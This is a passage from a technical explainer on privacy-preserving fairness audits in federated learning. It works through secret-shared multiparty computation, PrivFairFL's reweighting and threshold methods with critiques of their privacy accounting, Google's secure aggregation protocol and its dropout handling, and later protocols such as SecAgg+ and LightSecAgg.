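| Server 2 | 9, 8 | 6, 2 | 9×6 + 9×2 + 8×6 = 120 | 0 |
| Server 3 | 8, 4 | 2, 5 | 8×2 + 8×5 + 4×2 = 64 | 4 |

Multiplying (4 + 9 + 8) by (5 + 6 + 2) gives nine products, and for each one, some server holds both factors. The servers divide the products among themselves, and each adds up its own and keeps the last digit. The three digits sum to 13, whose last digit, 3, is the right answer. To hide its digit from the others, each server first adds a random digit, and these random digits sum to a multiple of 10. Each server then sends its result to one other server, so that every server again holds two shares. One multiplication therefore requires one short message from each server.

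Two servers cannot multiply this way. If the label is t₁ + t₂ and the count is c₁ + c₂, the product includes t₁c₂ and t₂c₁, and neither server holds both factors of either term. The servers therefore need matching sets of random numbers, prepared in advance with much heavier cryptography. To protect against a malicious server, the protocol also adds a secret tag to each share so that false values can be detected. Without this protection, the two-server image audit was already 200 times slower than the three-server one. The tags and the checks on the prepared numbers made it another seven times slower.

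Data owners must trust more of the operators in the faster protocols. With two servers, a label stays secret if at least one operator is honest. With three, any two operators can combine their shares and read the label, so at least two must be honest. The four-server protocol that PrivFairFL also uses requires at least three honest operators. If each operator independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of the labels being exposed would be 0.25% with two servers, 0.7% with three and 1.4% with four.

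### Counting by group without reading the group

Phones in federated learning already have the model, so each can run it on its own unencrypted data, and MPC is needed only to combine the results. PrivFairFL, by Pentyala and colleagues, relies on this and also corrects the unfairness it measures. One of its two methods reweights the training records before training, and the other searches for a separate decision threshold for each group after training.

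The first method gives all four combinations of group and outcome equal weight in training, however rare they are. To do this, the servers need the total number of records in each combination. A positive record might be an advert that the phone's owner liked. Suppose Ana, in group B, has 3 positive and 2 negative records on her phone, and Ben, in group A, has 4 positive and 1 negative. Each phone sends shares of its two counts and of a label T, which is 1 for group B and 0 for group A.

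An ordinary program would contain the instruction "if T = 1, add the count to group B's total, otherwise to group A's". The servers cannot follow it, because they would have to read T. They make two additions for every phone instead:

B's total ← B's total + T × count

A's total ← A's total + count − T × count

| | T | Positive records | To B | To A | Negative records | To B | To A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
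| Ana | 1 | 3 | 1×3 = 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 | 1×2 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 0×4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 | 0×1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Total | | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The servers perform the same steps for Ana and for Ben, so the timing of their work reveals nothing either. They use the product T × count in both additions, so they need two multiplications per phone.

A record's weight is the number of all records divided by four times the total for its combination. The weights here are 10/12 = 0.83 for a positive record in group B, 1.25 for a negative record in group B, 0.63 for a positive record in group A, and 2.5 for Ben's negative record, the only one in group A. Each of the four combinations then has a total weight of 2.5.

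### Noise that no server knows

Before they divide, the servers add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each total. If one server drew the noise, its operator could subtract it again. In PrivFairFL every server contributes secret random bits, and the protocol combines them into a hidden number u between −0.5 and 0.5. One honest server is enough to make u unpredictable. The servers then compute, still on shares,

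noise = −(1/ε) × sign(u) × ln(1 − 2|u|).

At ε = 1, u = 0.3 gives noise of 0.92, and u = −0.45 gives −2.3.

Pentyala illustrates the addition with two people whose values are 100 and 300. After adding up its shares of these values, one server holds 92 and the other 308. The noise is 7, split into shares of 3 and 4. Each server adds its share of the noise and publishes the result, and anyone can add the published numbers, 95 and 312, to get the noisy total, 407. Neither server learns the noise or the true total, 400. The result is as accurate as under central differential privacy.

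The published pseudocode computes the sign of u incorrectly. It uses a secure comparison that returns 1 if u is at least zero and 0 otherwise, but the formula needs 1 and −1. A program that followed the pseudocode exactly would add no noise when u is negative, which is half the time, and would never lower a total. It would therefore not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε. Doubling the comparison's result and subtracting 1 fixes the error. The original implementation may well do this, but Pentyala's dissertation repeats the faulty lines three years later.

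### From a fiftieth of a second to two weeks

Pentyala and colleagues tested PrivFairFL on the ratings that 109 people gave to 300 adverts each, and on film ratings from 75 people. The times below are for the advert ratings, again with at most one corrupt server.

| Servers | Corrupt server is | New weights | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Semi-honest | 0.10 s | 43,094 s (12 hours) |
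| 3 | Semi-honest | 0.02 s | 7,994 s (2.2 hours) |
| 2 | Malicious | 3.55 s | 1,199,060 s (14 days) |
| 3 | Malicious | 0.06 s | 16,832 s (4.7 hours) |
| 4 | Malicious | 0.02 s | 8,674 s (2.4 hours) |

Computing the weights takes 218 multiplications, two for each phone, and a few divisions and draws of noise. For the thresholds, every phone sends the group, true outcome and predicted probability for each of its records. The servers then try 1,001 thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, comparing every record's probability with each one. With about 26,000 training records, this takes 26 million secure comparisons and 105 million multiplications.

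The choice of servers can increase this work by a factor of up to 150. Protection against a malicious server makes the search 28 times slower with two servers and twice as slow with three. With four servers it adds almost no time, because several servers hold the same shares and can check one another's messages.

The phones could do most of the computation themselves. Each phone knows its own predictions and outcomes, so it could count how many of its records fall into each of the 1,001 steps while the data is still in readable form. The servers would then only need to multiply those counts by the phone's label. For all 109 phones, that would take no comparisons and about 218,000 multiplications, as many as computing weights for 109,000 phones. Pentyala and colleagues report that computing the weights for hundreds of thousands of clients takes about 0.8 seconds, so the search might take seconds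 or minutes instead of hours. However, a dishonest phone could send impossible counts, so the servers would have to check for them.

The timings come from single-threaded programs on machines in one data centre, with connections of up to 21 gigabits per second. Independent organisations would exchange the same messages over longer, slower connections. They would also have to avoid renting their machines from the same cloud company, whose staff could otherwise collect all the shares.

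Pentyala and colleagues do not report how many bytes the phones or servers send. For the weights, a phone has to send about 144 bytes in total to three servers (three numbers, with two 8-byte shares of each going to every server). For the threshold search, the multiplications alone would require three semi-honest servers to exchange about 2.5 gigabytes, and the comparisons would add considerably more.

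### Fairness at a privacy budget of 1

The tests compared PrivFairFL with a local method, in which each client randomises its group and adds noise to its own counts. The paper's "disparate impact" measure, unlike the 80% rule, compares the groups' true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of adverts or films its members liked that the model predicted they would like. An error of 0 means equal rates, and 0.26 means one group's rate is 26% higher.

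| Method, at ε = 1 | Adverts: accuracy | Adverts: error | Films: accuracy | Films: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training, no correction | 85.2% | 6.606 | 58.3% | 0.027 |
| New weights, local noise | 83.5% | 0.260 | 58.5% | 0.045 |
| New weights, MPC | 83.6% | 0.122 | 58.5% | 0.045 |
| Separate thresholds, MPC | 85.2% | 0.572 | 58.5% | 0.006 |

Noise drawn inside the MPC protocol halved the error on the advert dataset and made no difference on the film dataset. These results are averages of three runs without any measure of spread, so the evidence for the halving is weak. On another measure, statistical parity, the MPC version did slightly worse than local noise on both datasets. On the film dataset, both kinds of reweighting left the model less fair than no correction.

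The comparison also favours MPC because, at ε = 1, the noise in the MPC version hides only a single record, while randomised response hides a client's group however many records the client has.

The threshold method's result on the adverts looks better than it is. The two groups' true positive rates differed by only 0.8 percentage points because the model hardly ever recognised an advert that anybody liked. One rate was 1.57 times the other, and these averages, taken at face value, imply rates of about 1.4% and 2.2%. The model was still 85% accurate because most ratings were negative.

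### One record or one person

PrivFairFL's guarantee covers individual records, so a client's protection weakens with each record it holds. For a client with 50 records, the guarantee is 50ε for whether the client is present and 100ε for which group it belongs to, because changing its group lowers one group's totals by 50 and raises the other's by 50.

In the advert test, each client had 240 training records. Anyone who knows this and the number of clients can recover the four totals from the published weights to within a few records. Dividing group B's records by 240 then gives the exact number of clients in group B. Comparing two releases would reveal the group of a single client who joined between them, just as comparing exact counts would.

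Client-level protection needs noise scaled to the most a single client can change the totals. With 240 records per client, that maximum is 480, so at ε = 1 the noise on each total would have a standard deviation of about 680. The average total in the advert test is about 6,500, and the totals for rarer combinations are much smaller.

It is better for each client to report the fractions of its records that are positive and negative, which add up to 1. Changing a client's group then changes the totals by 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 clients. For the 24 women in the film test, the sum of the two totals would have an error of about 4, or 17%. Among a million phones with the same share of women, the error would still be 4, but out of 320,000. Client-level protection would therefore have made the test results much less accurate, but it would barely affect accuracy in a large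 phone network.

### A thousand thresholds and one budget

The threshold search also guarantees less privacy than Pentyala and colleagues state. At each of the 1,001 thresholds, the servers add noise of scale 1/ε to eight counts. Pentyala and colleagues give the total guarantee as ε because each record falls into only one of the eight cells. That is true for one threshold, but the same record is counted again at every other threshold with fresh noise, so the budgets add up and the guarantee for a single record is only 1,001ε. To bring the total back to ε = 1, each count would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400.

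*Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) uses a binary tree to count the records above a score threshold. Several organisations, such as hospitals, each add noise to their own results before sending them to a central server. Each organisation sorts its records by score into narrow intervals, then counts the records in each half of the range, each quarter, each eighth and so on down to the single intervals. The number of records above any threshold is the sum of at most one count from each level of the tree.

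With 1,024 intervals, the tree has ten levels, so a record affects ten counts instead of 1,001. Adding Laplace noise of scale 10 to each count would be enough for ε = 1. The noise in a sum of ten such counts has a standard deviation of about 45, compared with 1,400 for the direct method. Xue and Yu use Gaussian noise, so their guarantee also has a small δ. Servers running MPC could build one tree from everybody's shares and add the noise once, which would be more accurate than having each organisation add its own.

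For a single organisation that holds all the data, Xue and Yu propose a shortcut that would also suit MPC. It draws one noise value, shifts the whole curve of disparity against threshold up or down by that amount, and publishes only the threshold at which the curve crosses the permitted limit. They offer a proof that this is private, but the claim seems to be wrong. The curve falls in steps, only at the scores of actual records, so the published threshold always equals one record's score. Without that record, the same output would be impossible, and differential privacy allows this only with the tiny probability δ. With their noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the threshold has up to a 4% chance of exposing a given record near the crossing.

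Separate thresholds also raise a legal question, because two people with the same score can get different decisions depending on their group. Kilbertus and colleagues avoided such direct discrimination by not using the protected attribute as a model input.

Noise added during training can make a model more or less fair. In the advert test it raised the disparate impact error from 1.654 to 6.606, and in the film test it lowered the error from 0.096 to 0.027. Xue and Yu cite earlier experiments in which differential privacy made models less fair. Their analysis separates the error that privacy adds to the classifier from the error it adds to the fairness correction, so an operator can see which one needs more data or a larger privacy budget.

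Pentyala extends noise drawn inside MPC to music recommendation systems, where listeners need privacy and musicians want a fair share of attention. Reordering everyone's list inside MPC would be far too slow, so the servers only keep running totals and publish them with noise. Each listener's device uses these noisy totals to reorder its own list.

### When a phone or a server disappears

A phone can go offline as soon as the servers have its shares. The servers draw all the noise, so the remaining clients keep their protection. If each client added a portion of the noise instead, the total would shrink when some of them left. Training continues long after the weights are ready, for 800 rounds in the advert test, and the participating clients may change during that time. Pentyala and colleagues suggest recomputing the weights after a certain number of rounds. Doing so every 100 rounds would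 use the privacy budget eight times.

The servers, by contrast, all have to stay online until the end. If one of two servers loses its shares, every phone has to send its data again. With three servers, the data survives such a loss because any two servers together hold all three shares. In the example above, servers 1 and 2 hold the 4, 9 and 8 that make up Ana's label.

The two remaining servers cannot continue with the three-server protocol, because its fast multiplication needs all three. But server 1 could add its 4 and 9 and treat the result as one share, with server 2's 8 as the other. The servers could then switch to the two-server protocol without revealing the label. For the advert thresholds, the computation would take up to 12 hours instead of 2.2.

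A malicious server can also stop on purpose, and the tags that expose false values don't prevent this. In the two-week search with two servers, either operator could end the audit on the thirteenth day by switching off a machine. A company that runs one of the servers and expects a bad result has a reason to do so.

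## Google's 2017 secure aggregation protocol and how it survives dropout

PrivFairFL relies on servers run by independent organisations, but a company that runs federated learning on its customers' phones may have no such partners. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a Google protocol that needs only one server. The clients hold secret shares for one another, so the server still gets a correct sum if a large minority of clients drop out.

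Google designed the protocol to add up model updates, but it can also compute the sums an audit needs. The aggregator passes messages between client phones, which generally cannot connect to each other directly, and computes the total. The clients learn nothing about one another, and they see the total only if the aggregator publishes it.

### Masks that cancel in pairs

Ana, Ben and Chloe again have the labels 1, 0 and 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 10. Each pair of clients agrees on a random digit, called a pairwise mask. One client adds it to their label and the other subtracts it. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 4, Ana and Chloe on 2, and Ben and Chloe on 3.

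| | Label | Mask with Ana | Mask with Ben | Mask with Chloe | Sent to the aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | | +4 | +2 | 7 |
| Ben | 0 | −4 | | +3 | 9 |
| Chloe | 1 | −2 | −3 | | 6 |
| Total, modulo 10 | 2 | | | | 2 |

Ben's numbers sum to −1, which is 9 modulo 10. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the three uploads have the same total as the three labels. Like a single secret share, Ana's 7 reveals nothing by itself.

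A model update may have a million entries, and each entry needs its own mask. If the clients sent each other whole masks, a client with a thousand partners would send a thousand times as much data as its update contains. Each pair of clients therefore agrees on a short seed using Diffie-Hellman key agreement, which relies on the same property of powers as LinkedIn's encrypted join. Suppose everybody calculates with powers of 5 modulo 23. Ana chooses the secret key 3 and publishes 5³, which is 10 modulo 23. Ben chooses 7 and publishes 5⁷, which is 17. Ana raises Ben's 17 to the power 3, Ben raises Ana's 10 to the power 7, and both get 14.

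The aggregator relays the 10 and the 17, but with numbers of realistic size it could not feasibly compute the 14 from them. Both phones then feed the 14 into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. They get the same list, so one phone can add it as a mask and the other can subtract it. A public key is only 32 bytes, however long the mask is.

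### Recovering the masks of a missing client

Suppose Chloe's phone loses its connection before it sends her masked value of 6. The aggregator adds Ana's 7 to Ben's 9 and gets 16, or 6 modulo 10, which must be wrong because two people cannot include six members of group B. The total still contains the masks that Chloe's upload would have cancelled, 2 from Ana and 3 from Ben. Subtracting both from 6 gives 1, the correct count for Ana and Ben.

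The aggregator could ask Ana and Ben for the seeds they shared with Chloe. But if Ben's phone also disconnects before responding, Ana has to reveal the seed she shared with Ben too, and a large group could need as many recovery rounds as it has clients. In an earlier protocol by Gergely Ács and Claude Castelluccia, the recovery step failed if anyone else dropped out during it.

Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by having each client hand out shares of its secret key before anyone uploads data. They use Adi Shamir's 1979 (t, n) secret-sharing scheme, in which any t of the n shares are enough to recover the secret. With t = 2, the shares are points on a straight line. Suppose Chloe's secret key is 4 and the arithmetic is modulo 11. Her phone picks a random slope, 3, which gives the line 4 + 3x.

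- Ana receives the value at x = 1, which is 7.
- Ben receives the value at x = 2, which is 10.
- Chloe keeps the value at x = 3, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11.

If Chloe drops out, Ana and Ben send their shares of her key to the aggregator. The line rises by 3 between x = 1 and x = 2, so its value at x = 0 is 7 − 3 = 4, which is Chloe's key. Ana's 7 alone would be useless, because a line through that point can have any of the eleven possible values at x = 0. A threshold of 3 needs a parabola, and in general a threshold of t needs a polynomial of degree t − 1.

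The aggregator combines Chloe's key with Ana's and Ben's public keys to recreate both missing masks. In a group of a thousand clients, it could recreate all 999 of her masks with this one key. The recovery still works if more phones disconnect while it is running, as long as at least t phones respond.

### Why each client adds a second mask

Chloe's phone may only have been slow. If her masked value of 6 arrives after the aggregator has given up waiting and reconstructed her key, the aggregator can use both her masks to compute 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 and conclude that her label is 1. This could happen even if the aggregator followed the protocol, and a malicious aggregator could cause it deliberately by falsely reporting that she had dropped out.

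Each client therefore also adds a personal mask, generated from a seed that it never reveals in full to anyone. If Chloe's personal mask is 9, her phone sends 6 + 9 = 15, which is 5 modulo 10. Once the aggregator has removed her pairwise masks, it gets 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, which is 0 modulo 10. That result is equally likely to come from a label of 1 with a personal mask of 9 or a label of 0 with a personal mask of 0.

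Personal masks do not cancel, so the aggregator has to remove those of the clients whose uploads it counts. Each client therefore splits its personal seed into Shamir shares, as it does with its secret key. For each client, the aggregator may collect shares of the secret key if the client dropped out, or shares of the personal seed if the upload arrived, but never both. Honest clients refuse to send both kinds of share for the same client. If an upload arrives after its sender has been treated as dropped out, the personal mask still hides it. Counted uploads are protected by the pairwise masks, which disappear only in the total.

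### The four rounds

The full protocol runs as follows, with a threshold of two and with Chloe dropping out after the second round.

1. Key exchange. Each client creates two key pairs, one for the pairwise masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients. The aggregator passes on the public keys.
2. Sharing of seeds. Each client draws a personal seed and splits both this seed and its secret mask key into shares. It encrypts each share for the client that will hold it, and the aggregator delivers the shares without being able to read them.
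3. Masked upload. Ana's personal mask is 5 and Ben's is 8, so Ana sends 7 + 5 = 12, or 2, and Ben sends 9 + 8 = 17, or 7. The aggregator adds these and gets 9. Nothing arrives from Chloe.
4. Unmasking. The aggregator tells Ana and Ben who has uploaded. They send their shares of each other's and their own personal seeds, and of Chloe's secret key. The aggregator removes the personal masks (9 − 13 = −4, or 6) and then Chloe's pairwise masks (6 − 5 = 1).

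The effect of a dropout depends on when it happens. Clients add masks only for partners that completed the second round, so a client that leaves before finishing that round needs no recovery. A client that leaves after its upload still counts in the total, as long as enough others stay for the unmasking.

Clients need new keys for every run. If Chloe reused her mask key and completed the next run, the aggregator could already compute her pairwise masks and would also receive her personal seed.

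Phones have to stay online through all of these rounds, which has limited Google's use of secure aggregation, according to *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026). Gascón and Raykova introduce a newer protocol in which a phone submits its data in a single message.

### How many clients must survive

Clients unmask a total only if at least t uploads arrived. In the example, if Ben dropped out as well as Chloe, Ana's phone would not send its shares, because the total would be just her own label. The aggregator would have only masked numbers, which reveal nothing, and the audit would fail and have to start again. It would also fail if enough uploads arrived but fewer than t clients stayed for the unmasking.

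The choice of t depends on the attacker. Clients who collude only with one another learn nothing about the other clients at any threshold. Against a semi-honest aggregator, the proof requires that fewer than t clients collude with it, since t clients would have enough shares to reconstruct everyone's secrets.

A malicious aggregator can lie about who dropped out. It could tell half the clients that a particular client had dropped out and the other half that it had uploaded, then collect its key shares from the first half and its seed shares from the second. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues add a round before unmasking. Each client signs the list of uploaders it received and sends shares only after seeing at least t valid signatures on the same list.

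An honest client signs one list, but a colluding client may sign two. If c of the n clients collude, the aggregator can obtain at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c signatures. Two conflicting lists would need 2t, so the protocol is safe if

2t > n + c.

The table applies this rule to 1,000 clients.

| Clients colluding with a malicious aggregator | Smallest threshold | Clients that may drop out | Honest clients in any total |
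|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 501 | 499 | At least 501 |
| 100 | 551 | 449 | At least 451 |
| 333 | 667 | 333 | At least 334 |

Protecting against more colluders therefore reduces tolerance for dropout. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) described an earlier version without the signature round, so it needed higher thresholds. These were two thirds of the clients against an aggregator that lied about dropouts, and four fifths if the aggregator could also read some clients' memory.

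All these thresholds leave room for ordinary dropout. In Google's deployed system, an average of 6% to 10% of devices dropped out, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), and the server typically selected 130% of the number it needed. Dropout in individual rounds can be higher than the average, however, and Google's engineers once found that far more devices were dropping out than they had expected.

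### Traffic and computing time

Without any protection, a client would send 2.1 megabytes for a vector of about a million 16-bit numbers. With 1,024 clients, the protocol raises this to 3.6 megabytes, or 1.73 times as much. Keys and shares account for only 0.23 megabytes. Most of the increase comes from lengthening each entry from 16 bits to 26, the length that a sum of 1,024 such numbers can need. Masked entries must be this long because the masks span the full range of possible sums.

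With 16,384 clients and the same vector, the factor is 3.62, because each client exchanges keys and shares with every other client. With a vector 16 times longer (about 17 million entries), the factor falls to 1.98. But for an audit with eight counts, keys and shares would make up nearly all the traffic.

The next table shows how the costs grow with the number of clients, n, and the vector length, m, leaving out constant factors.

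| | Each client | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | n² + mn | mn² |
| Communication | n + m | n² + mn |
| Storage | n + m | n² + m |

The aggregator's computation is the most sensitive to dropout. Bonawitz and colleagues measured it with a single-threaded Java program and vectors of 100,000 entries, excluding network delays. They tested the kind of dropout that requires the most computation, in which clients leave after sharing their seeds but before uploading. The mask counts in the last column follow from the protocol.

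| Clients | Dropout | Aggregator's time | Masks to regenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 2.0 s | 500 |
| 500 | 10% | 62 s | 22,950 |
| 500 | 30% | 143 s | 52,850 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 4.9 s | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 181 s | 90,900 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 414 s | 210,700 |

The aggregator has to remove one personal mask for each client that uploads and, for each client that drops out, one pairwise mask for every client that uploaded. If 100 of 1,000 clients drop out, it has to regenerate 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairwise masks and 900 personal ones. If 300 drop out, the number of pairwise masks rises to 300 × 700 = 210,000, or 2.3 times as many. The measured time also rose by a factor of 2.3. Doubling the number of clients at the same dropout rate quadruples the number of pairwise masks, but the measured time rose by a factor of only about 2.9.

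Each client needed 0.85 seconds of computing time in a group of 500 and 1.7 seconds in a group of 1,000, and dropout did not significantly change these times.

Bonawitz and colleagues also ran the protocol between data centres in different places, this time with network delays but less than 1% dropout. It took about 15 seconds with 500 clients and 28 seconds with 1,000, and each client transferred roughly a megabyte. The test does not show how long the protocol takes on phones with poor connections, where the aggregator must wait in each round for the slowest client or a timeout.

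Because the server's work grows quadratically with the number of clients, Google's deployed system limited each run to hundreds of clients. The server divided larger populations into groups, ran the protocol separately in each one, and added up the group totals without further protection. If 10,000 clients form 100 groups of 100 and 10% drop out, the server has to regenerate about 90,000 pairwise masks (100 × 10 × 90) instead of 9 million. But it also sees 100 group totals rather than one overall total.

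### An audit as a vector of counts

An audit can use the protocol without changing the cryptography. Suppose a company wants to know whether a wake-word detector works equally well for groups A and B. Each phone runs the detector on ten of its owner's recordings and counts four outcomes: wake words detected, wake words missed, false alarms, and other speech correctly ignored. It then fills in a list of eight numbers, with these counts in the four places for its owner's group and zeros in the other four.

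| | A: detected | A: missed | A: false alarm | A: ignored | B: detected | B: missed | B: false alarm | B: ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The detector recognised 7 of 8 wake words in group A, or 88%, and 11 of 16 in group B, or 69%. The equal opportunity gap is therefore 19 percentage points.

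Each phone sends zeros for the other group's four counts, because if it sent only its own group's counts, their positions would reveal its group. The masks then make all eight numbers look random. For 1,000 phones with up to 200 recordings each, no total can exceed 200,000, which fits into 18 bits.

In this version, a phone with more recordings has more influence on the result. To give every client equal weight, as Juarez and Korolova do, each phone can send its accuracy and a 1 for its own group and zeros for the other. The totals then give the number of clients in each group and their average accuracy. A hospital with patients from both groups would fill in all eight counts.

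Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, use secure aggregation to reveal even less. Their method trains a fair model across clients and needs to know the equal opportunity gap in every round of training. The aggregator first obtains the number of true positives that a perfect model would find in each group, as a share of all records. In the wake-word example, this corresponds to the 8 wake words in group A and the 16 in group B. Each client then divides its own detections by the total for the relevant group, with a minus sign for group A. Ana sends 6/16 = 0.375, Ben sends −7/8 = −0.875 and Chloe sends 5/16 = 0.3125, all masked. The sum is −0.1875, the same 19-point gap, and the aggregator never learns the two groups' separate detection rates. (The protocol adds whole numbers, so in practice the clients have to scale and round these fractions.)

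This saving can make the audit wrong when a client drops out between the two sums. If Chloe takes part in the first sum but not the second, her wake words are counted in the denominator but her detections are missing from the numerator. The masks still cancel correctly, but the result is 0.375 − 0.875 = −0.5, an apparent gap of 50 points. The gap between Ana and Ben is only 12.5 points (6 of 8 against 7 of 8). The risk is greater in FairFed because the aggregator collects the group totals only once, at the start of training. If each client sends all its counts in one vector, the numerator and denominator always come from the same clients.

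The protocol recovers Chloe's masks but not her data, so dropout can still bias the audit. Without her counts, the measured gap shrinks from 19 points to 12.5.

### What the totals reveal

A semi-honest aggregator learns the eight totals and which clients contributed to them. It does not learn any client's counts or which half of a client's vector contained the zeros. In the example, if the aggregator knows that each phone tested ten recordings, it can tell from the 10 results for group A and the 20 for group B that one of the three people belongs to group A, but not which one.

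If Ben colludes with the aggregator, they can subtract his counts from the totals. Only zeros remain for group A, so Ana and Chloe must both belong to group B. Even without collusion, the totals reveal the surviving clients' groups whenever they all belong to the same one.

This is a realistic problem when groups are unequal in size. Suppose 1% of clients belong to group B and the aggregator receives a total from 100 clients chosen at random. The chance that none of them belongs to B is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 501 clients, it falls below 1%. If 10,000 clients are divided into 100 sets of 100, as they would be in Google's system, about 37 sets will have no members of B, and their totals will reveal the group membership of some 3,700 people to the aggregator. Most of these people belong to the majority and may not mind. But in an app whose users mostly belong to a minority, the people exposed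 would include members of that minority.

If exactly one survivor belongs to group B, the four totals for B are that person's own counts. The aggregator does not know whose they are, but it might guess if it has other information about how many recordings each phone holds. A threshold of 501 does not prevent this, because it guarantees a minimum number of clients in total, not in each group. The aggregator also cannot check a group's size before unmasking, because it cannot read the counts until then. It learns even more if it collects totals repeatedly.

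Preventing these inferences requires adding noise. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that adding noise once to the total of each group of 1,024 clients, instead of to every client's report, reduces the error of an estimated average by a factor of 32, the square root of 1,024.

### False counts and invented clients

The masks also hide dishonest inputs. Suppose group B's honest phones detected 560 of 800 wake words, or 70%. If one more phone reports 400 detections and no misses, the rate becomes 960 of 1,200, or 80%. Bonawitz and colleagues do not check whether inputs are plausible. They note that Google can spot an obviously absurd model update and repeat the round with other clients, but that a client who merely doubles its values would be hard to detect. Cryptographic proofs that each input lies in the permitted range would have required more resources than the entire protocol, at least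 with the methods they considered in 2017. A dishonest client can also stop the audit by sending malformed messages that make the others abort.

A malicious aggregator can mount a more dangerous attack by inventing clients. If it groups Ana with 999 fake phones that all send zeros, the total is Ana's own vector. A threshold of 501 does not help, because every fake phone counts as a survivor. The 2017 protocol counters this with an independent registry that ties each public key to a known client, so the aggregator cannot create its own identities. If the company under audit also controls the registry, however, it could register fake phones.

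Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, describe scalable defences against such invented clients as an open problem. By their account, the protocol guarantees only that an honest-but-curious server sees no more than aggregates. It therefore keeps each person's demographic group private from a company that follows the rules or later suffers a data breach, but not from one that fakes most of the clients in its own audit.

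## Later secure aggregation protocols and what they cost for a short audit vector

In the 2017 protocol, every client exchanges keys and shares with every other client, and the aggregator must regenerate hundreds of masks for each client that drops out. Google kept this work manageable by running the protocol in small groups, but this let it see each group's total. Later designs give each client fewer partners, recover all the masks in one step, or leave the unmasking to a small committee of clients. These designs were mostly meant for long model updates, and the protocols rank differently when each client sends only eight counts.

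### A few neighbours for each client

*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol, known as SecAgg+, that keeps the pairwise masks but gives each client only a small random set of neighbours. The masks still cancel in the total, and only a client's neighbours hold shares of its secrets.

Three neighbours per client would be too few. Suppose each of 10,000 clients has three neighbours, any two of whom can reconstruct its secrets, and 5% of all clients collude with the aggregator. The chance that at least two of a client's three neighbours collude is about 0.7%, so the aggregator could read the data of about 70 clients. If another 5% drop out, about 70 clients would similarly lose at least two neighbours, leaving too few to remove their masks, and even one remaining mask would make the total unusable.

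However, the number of neighbours needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues' protocol can handle a billion clients against a semi-honest aggregator, with the same overhead per client as the 2017 protocol has with a thousand. With a more hostile aggregator, each client needs 300 neighbours when there are 10,000 clients, of whom 5% are corrupt and 5% drop out. Each client's data is then summed with that of at least 5,000 others.

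That is weaker than the 2017 guarantee, which covers all honest clients that stay. An aggregator that lies might obtain the total for half the clients. If that half is 5,000 clients and the audited group makes up 0.1% of them, the total would include about five members of the group. SecAgg+ also relies on colluders being scattered at random among the neighbourhoods, and even then a small probability of failure remains.

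Both the clients and the aggregator do less work. If 100 of 1,000 clients drop out and each has 50 neighbours, the aggregator regenerates about 4,500 pairwise masks, compared with 90,000 when every pair of clients shares a mask. The number of masks to regenerate still rises with each dropout.

### One mask for the whole sum

*LightSecAgg* (So et al., 2021) replaces pairwise masks with individual ones. Each client draws its own mask, gives every other client a share of it, and uploads its data with the mask added. The aggregator needs only the sum of the surviving clients' masks, which it can recover from sums of shares because adding shares of two numbers gives a share of their sum.

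Suppose Ana's label is 1, Ben's is 0, and Chloe drops out before uploading. All arithmetic is modulo 11. Ana's mask is 4 and Ben's is 9. Each mask is the value of a line at x = 0, as in the earlier example of Shamir's scheme.

| | Line | Share held by Ana (x = 1) | Share held by Ben (x = 2) | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Ben | 9 + 5x | 3 | 8 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
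| Sum, modulo 11 | | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Ana sends the aggregator the 10 and Ben sends the 7. The line through these points falls by 3 at each step, so its value at x = 0 is 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Subtracting 2 from the uploaded total of 3 leaves 1, the correct count for Ana and Ben. The calculation does not use Chloe's mask, and the aggregator would still reconstruct only one mask if 300 of 1,000 clients had left.

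The protocol works as long as the survivors outnumber the colluders. With 200 clients it can withstand 100 colluders and 99 dropouts, but tolerating that many requires a lot of communication. The length of each share is the length of the mask divided by the number of survivors in excess of colluders. At the limit this excess is one, so each share is as long as the mask, and a client sends shares totaling 199 times the length of its update. If the operator plans for 60 dropouts instead, the excess is 40 and the shares total about five times the length of the update. Clients can send the shares while they train, because the masks don't depend on the data.

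In tests with up to 200 clients, So and colleagues aggregated updates 8.5 to 12.7 times as fast as with the 2017 protocol and 2.9 to 4.4 times as fast as with SecAgg+. Most of the gain came from reducing the aggregator's work. They assume that the aggregator follows the protocol. An aggregator that obtained two sums of masks, one including Chloe's and one without it, could subtract them to find her mask and reveal her data.

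### The least that dropout tolerance can cost

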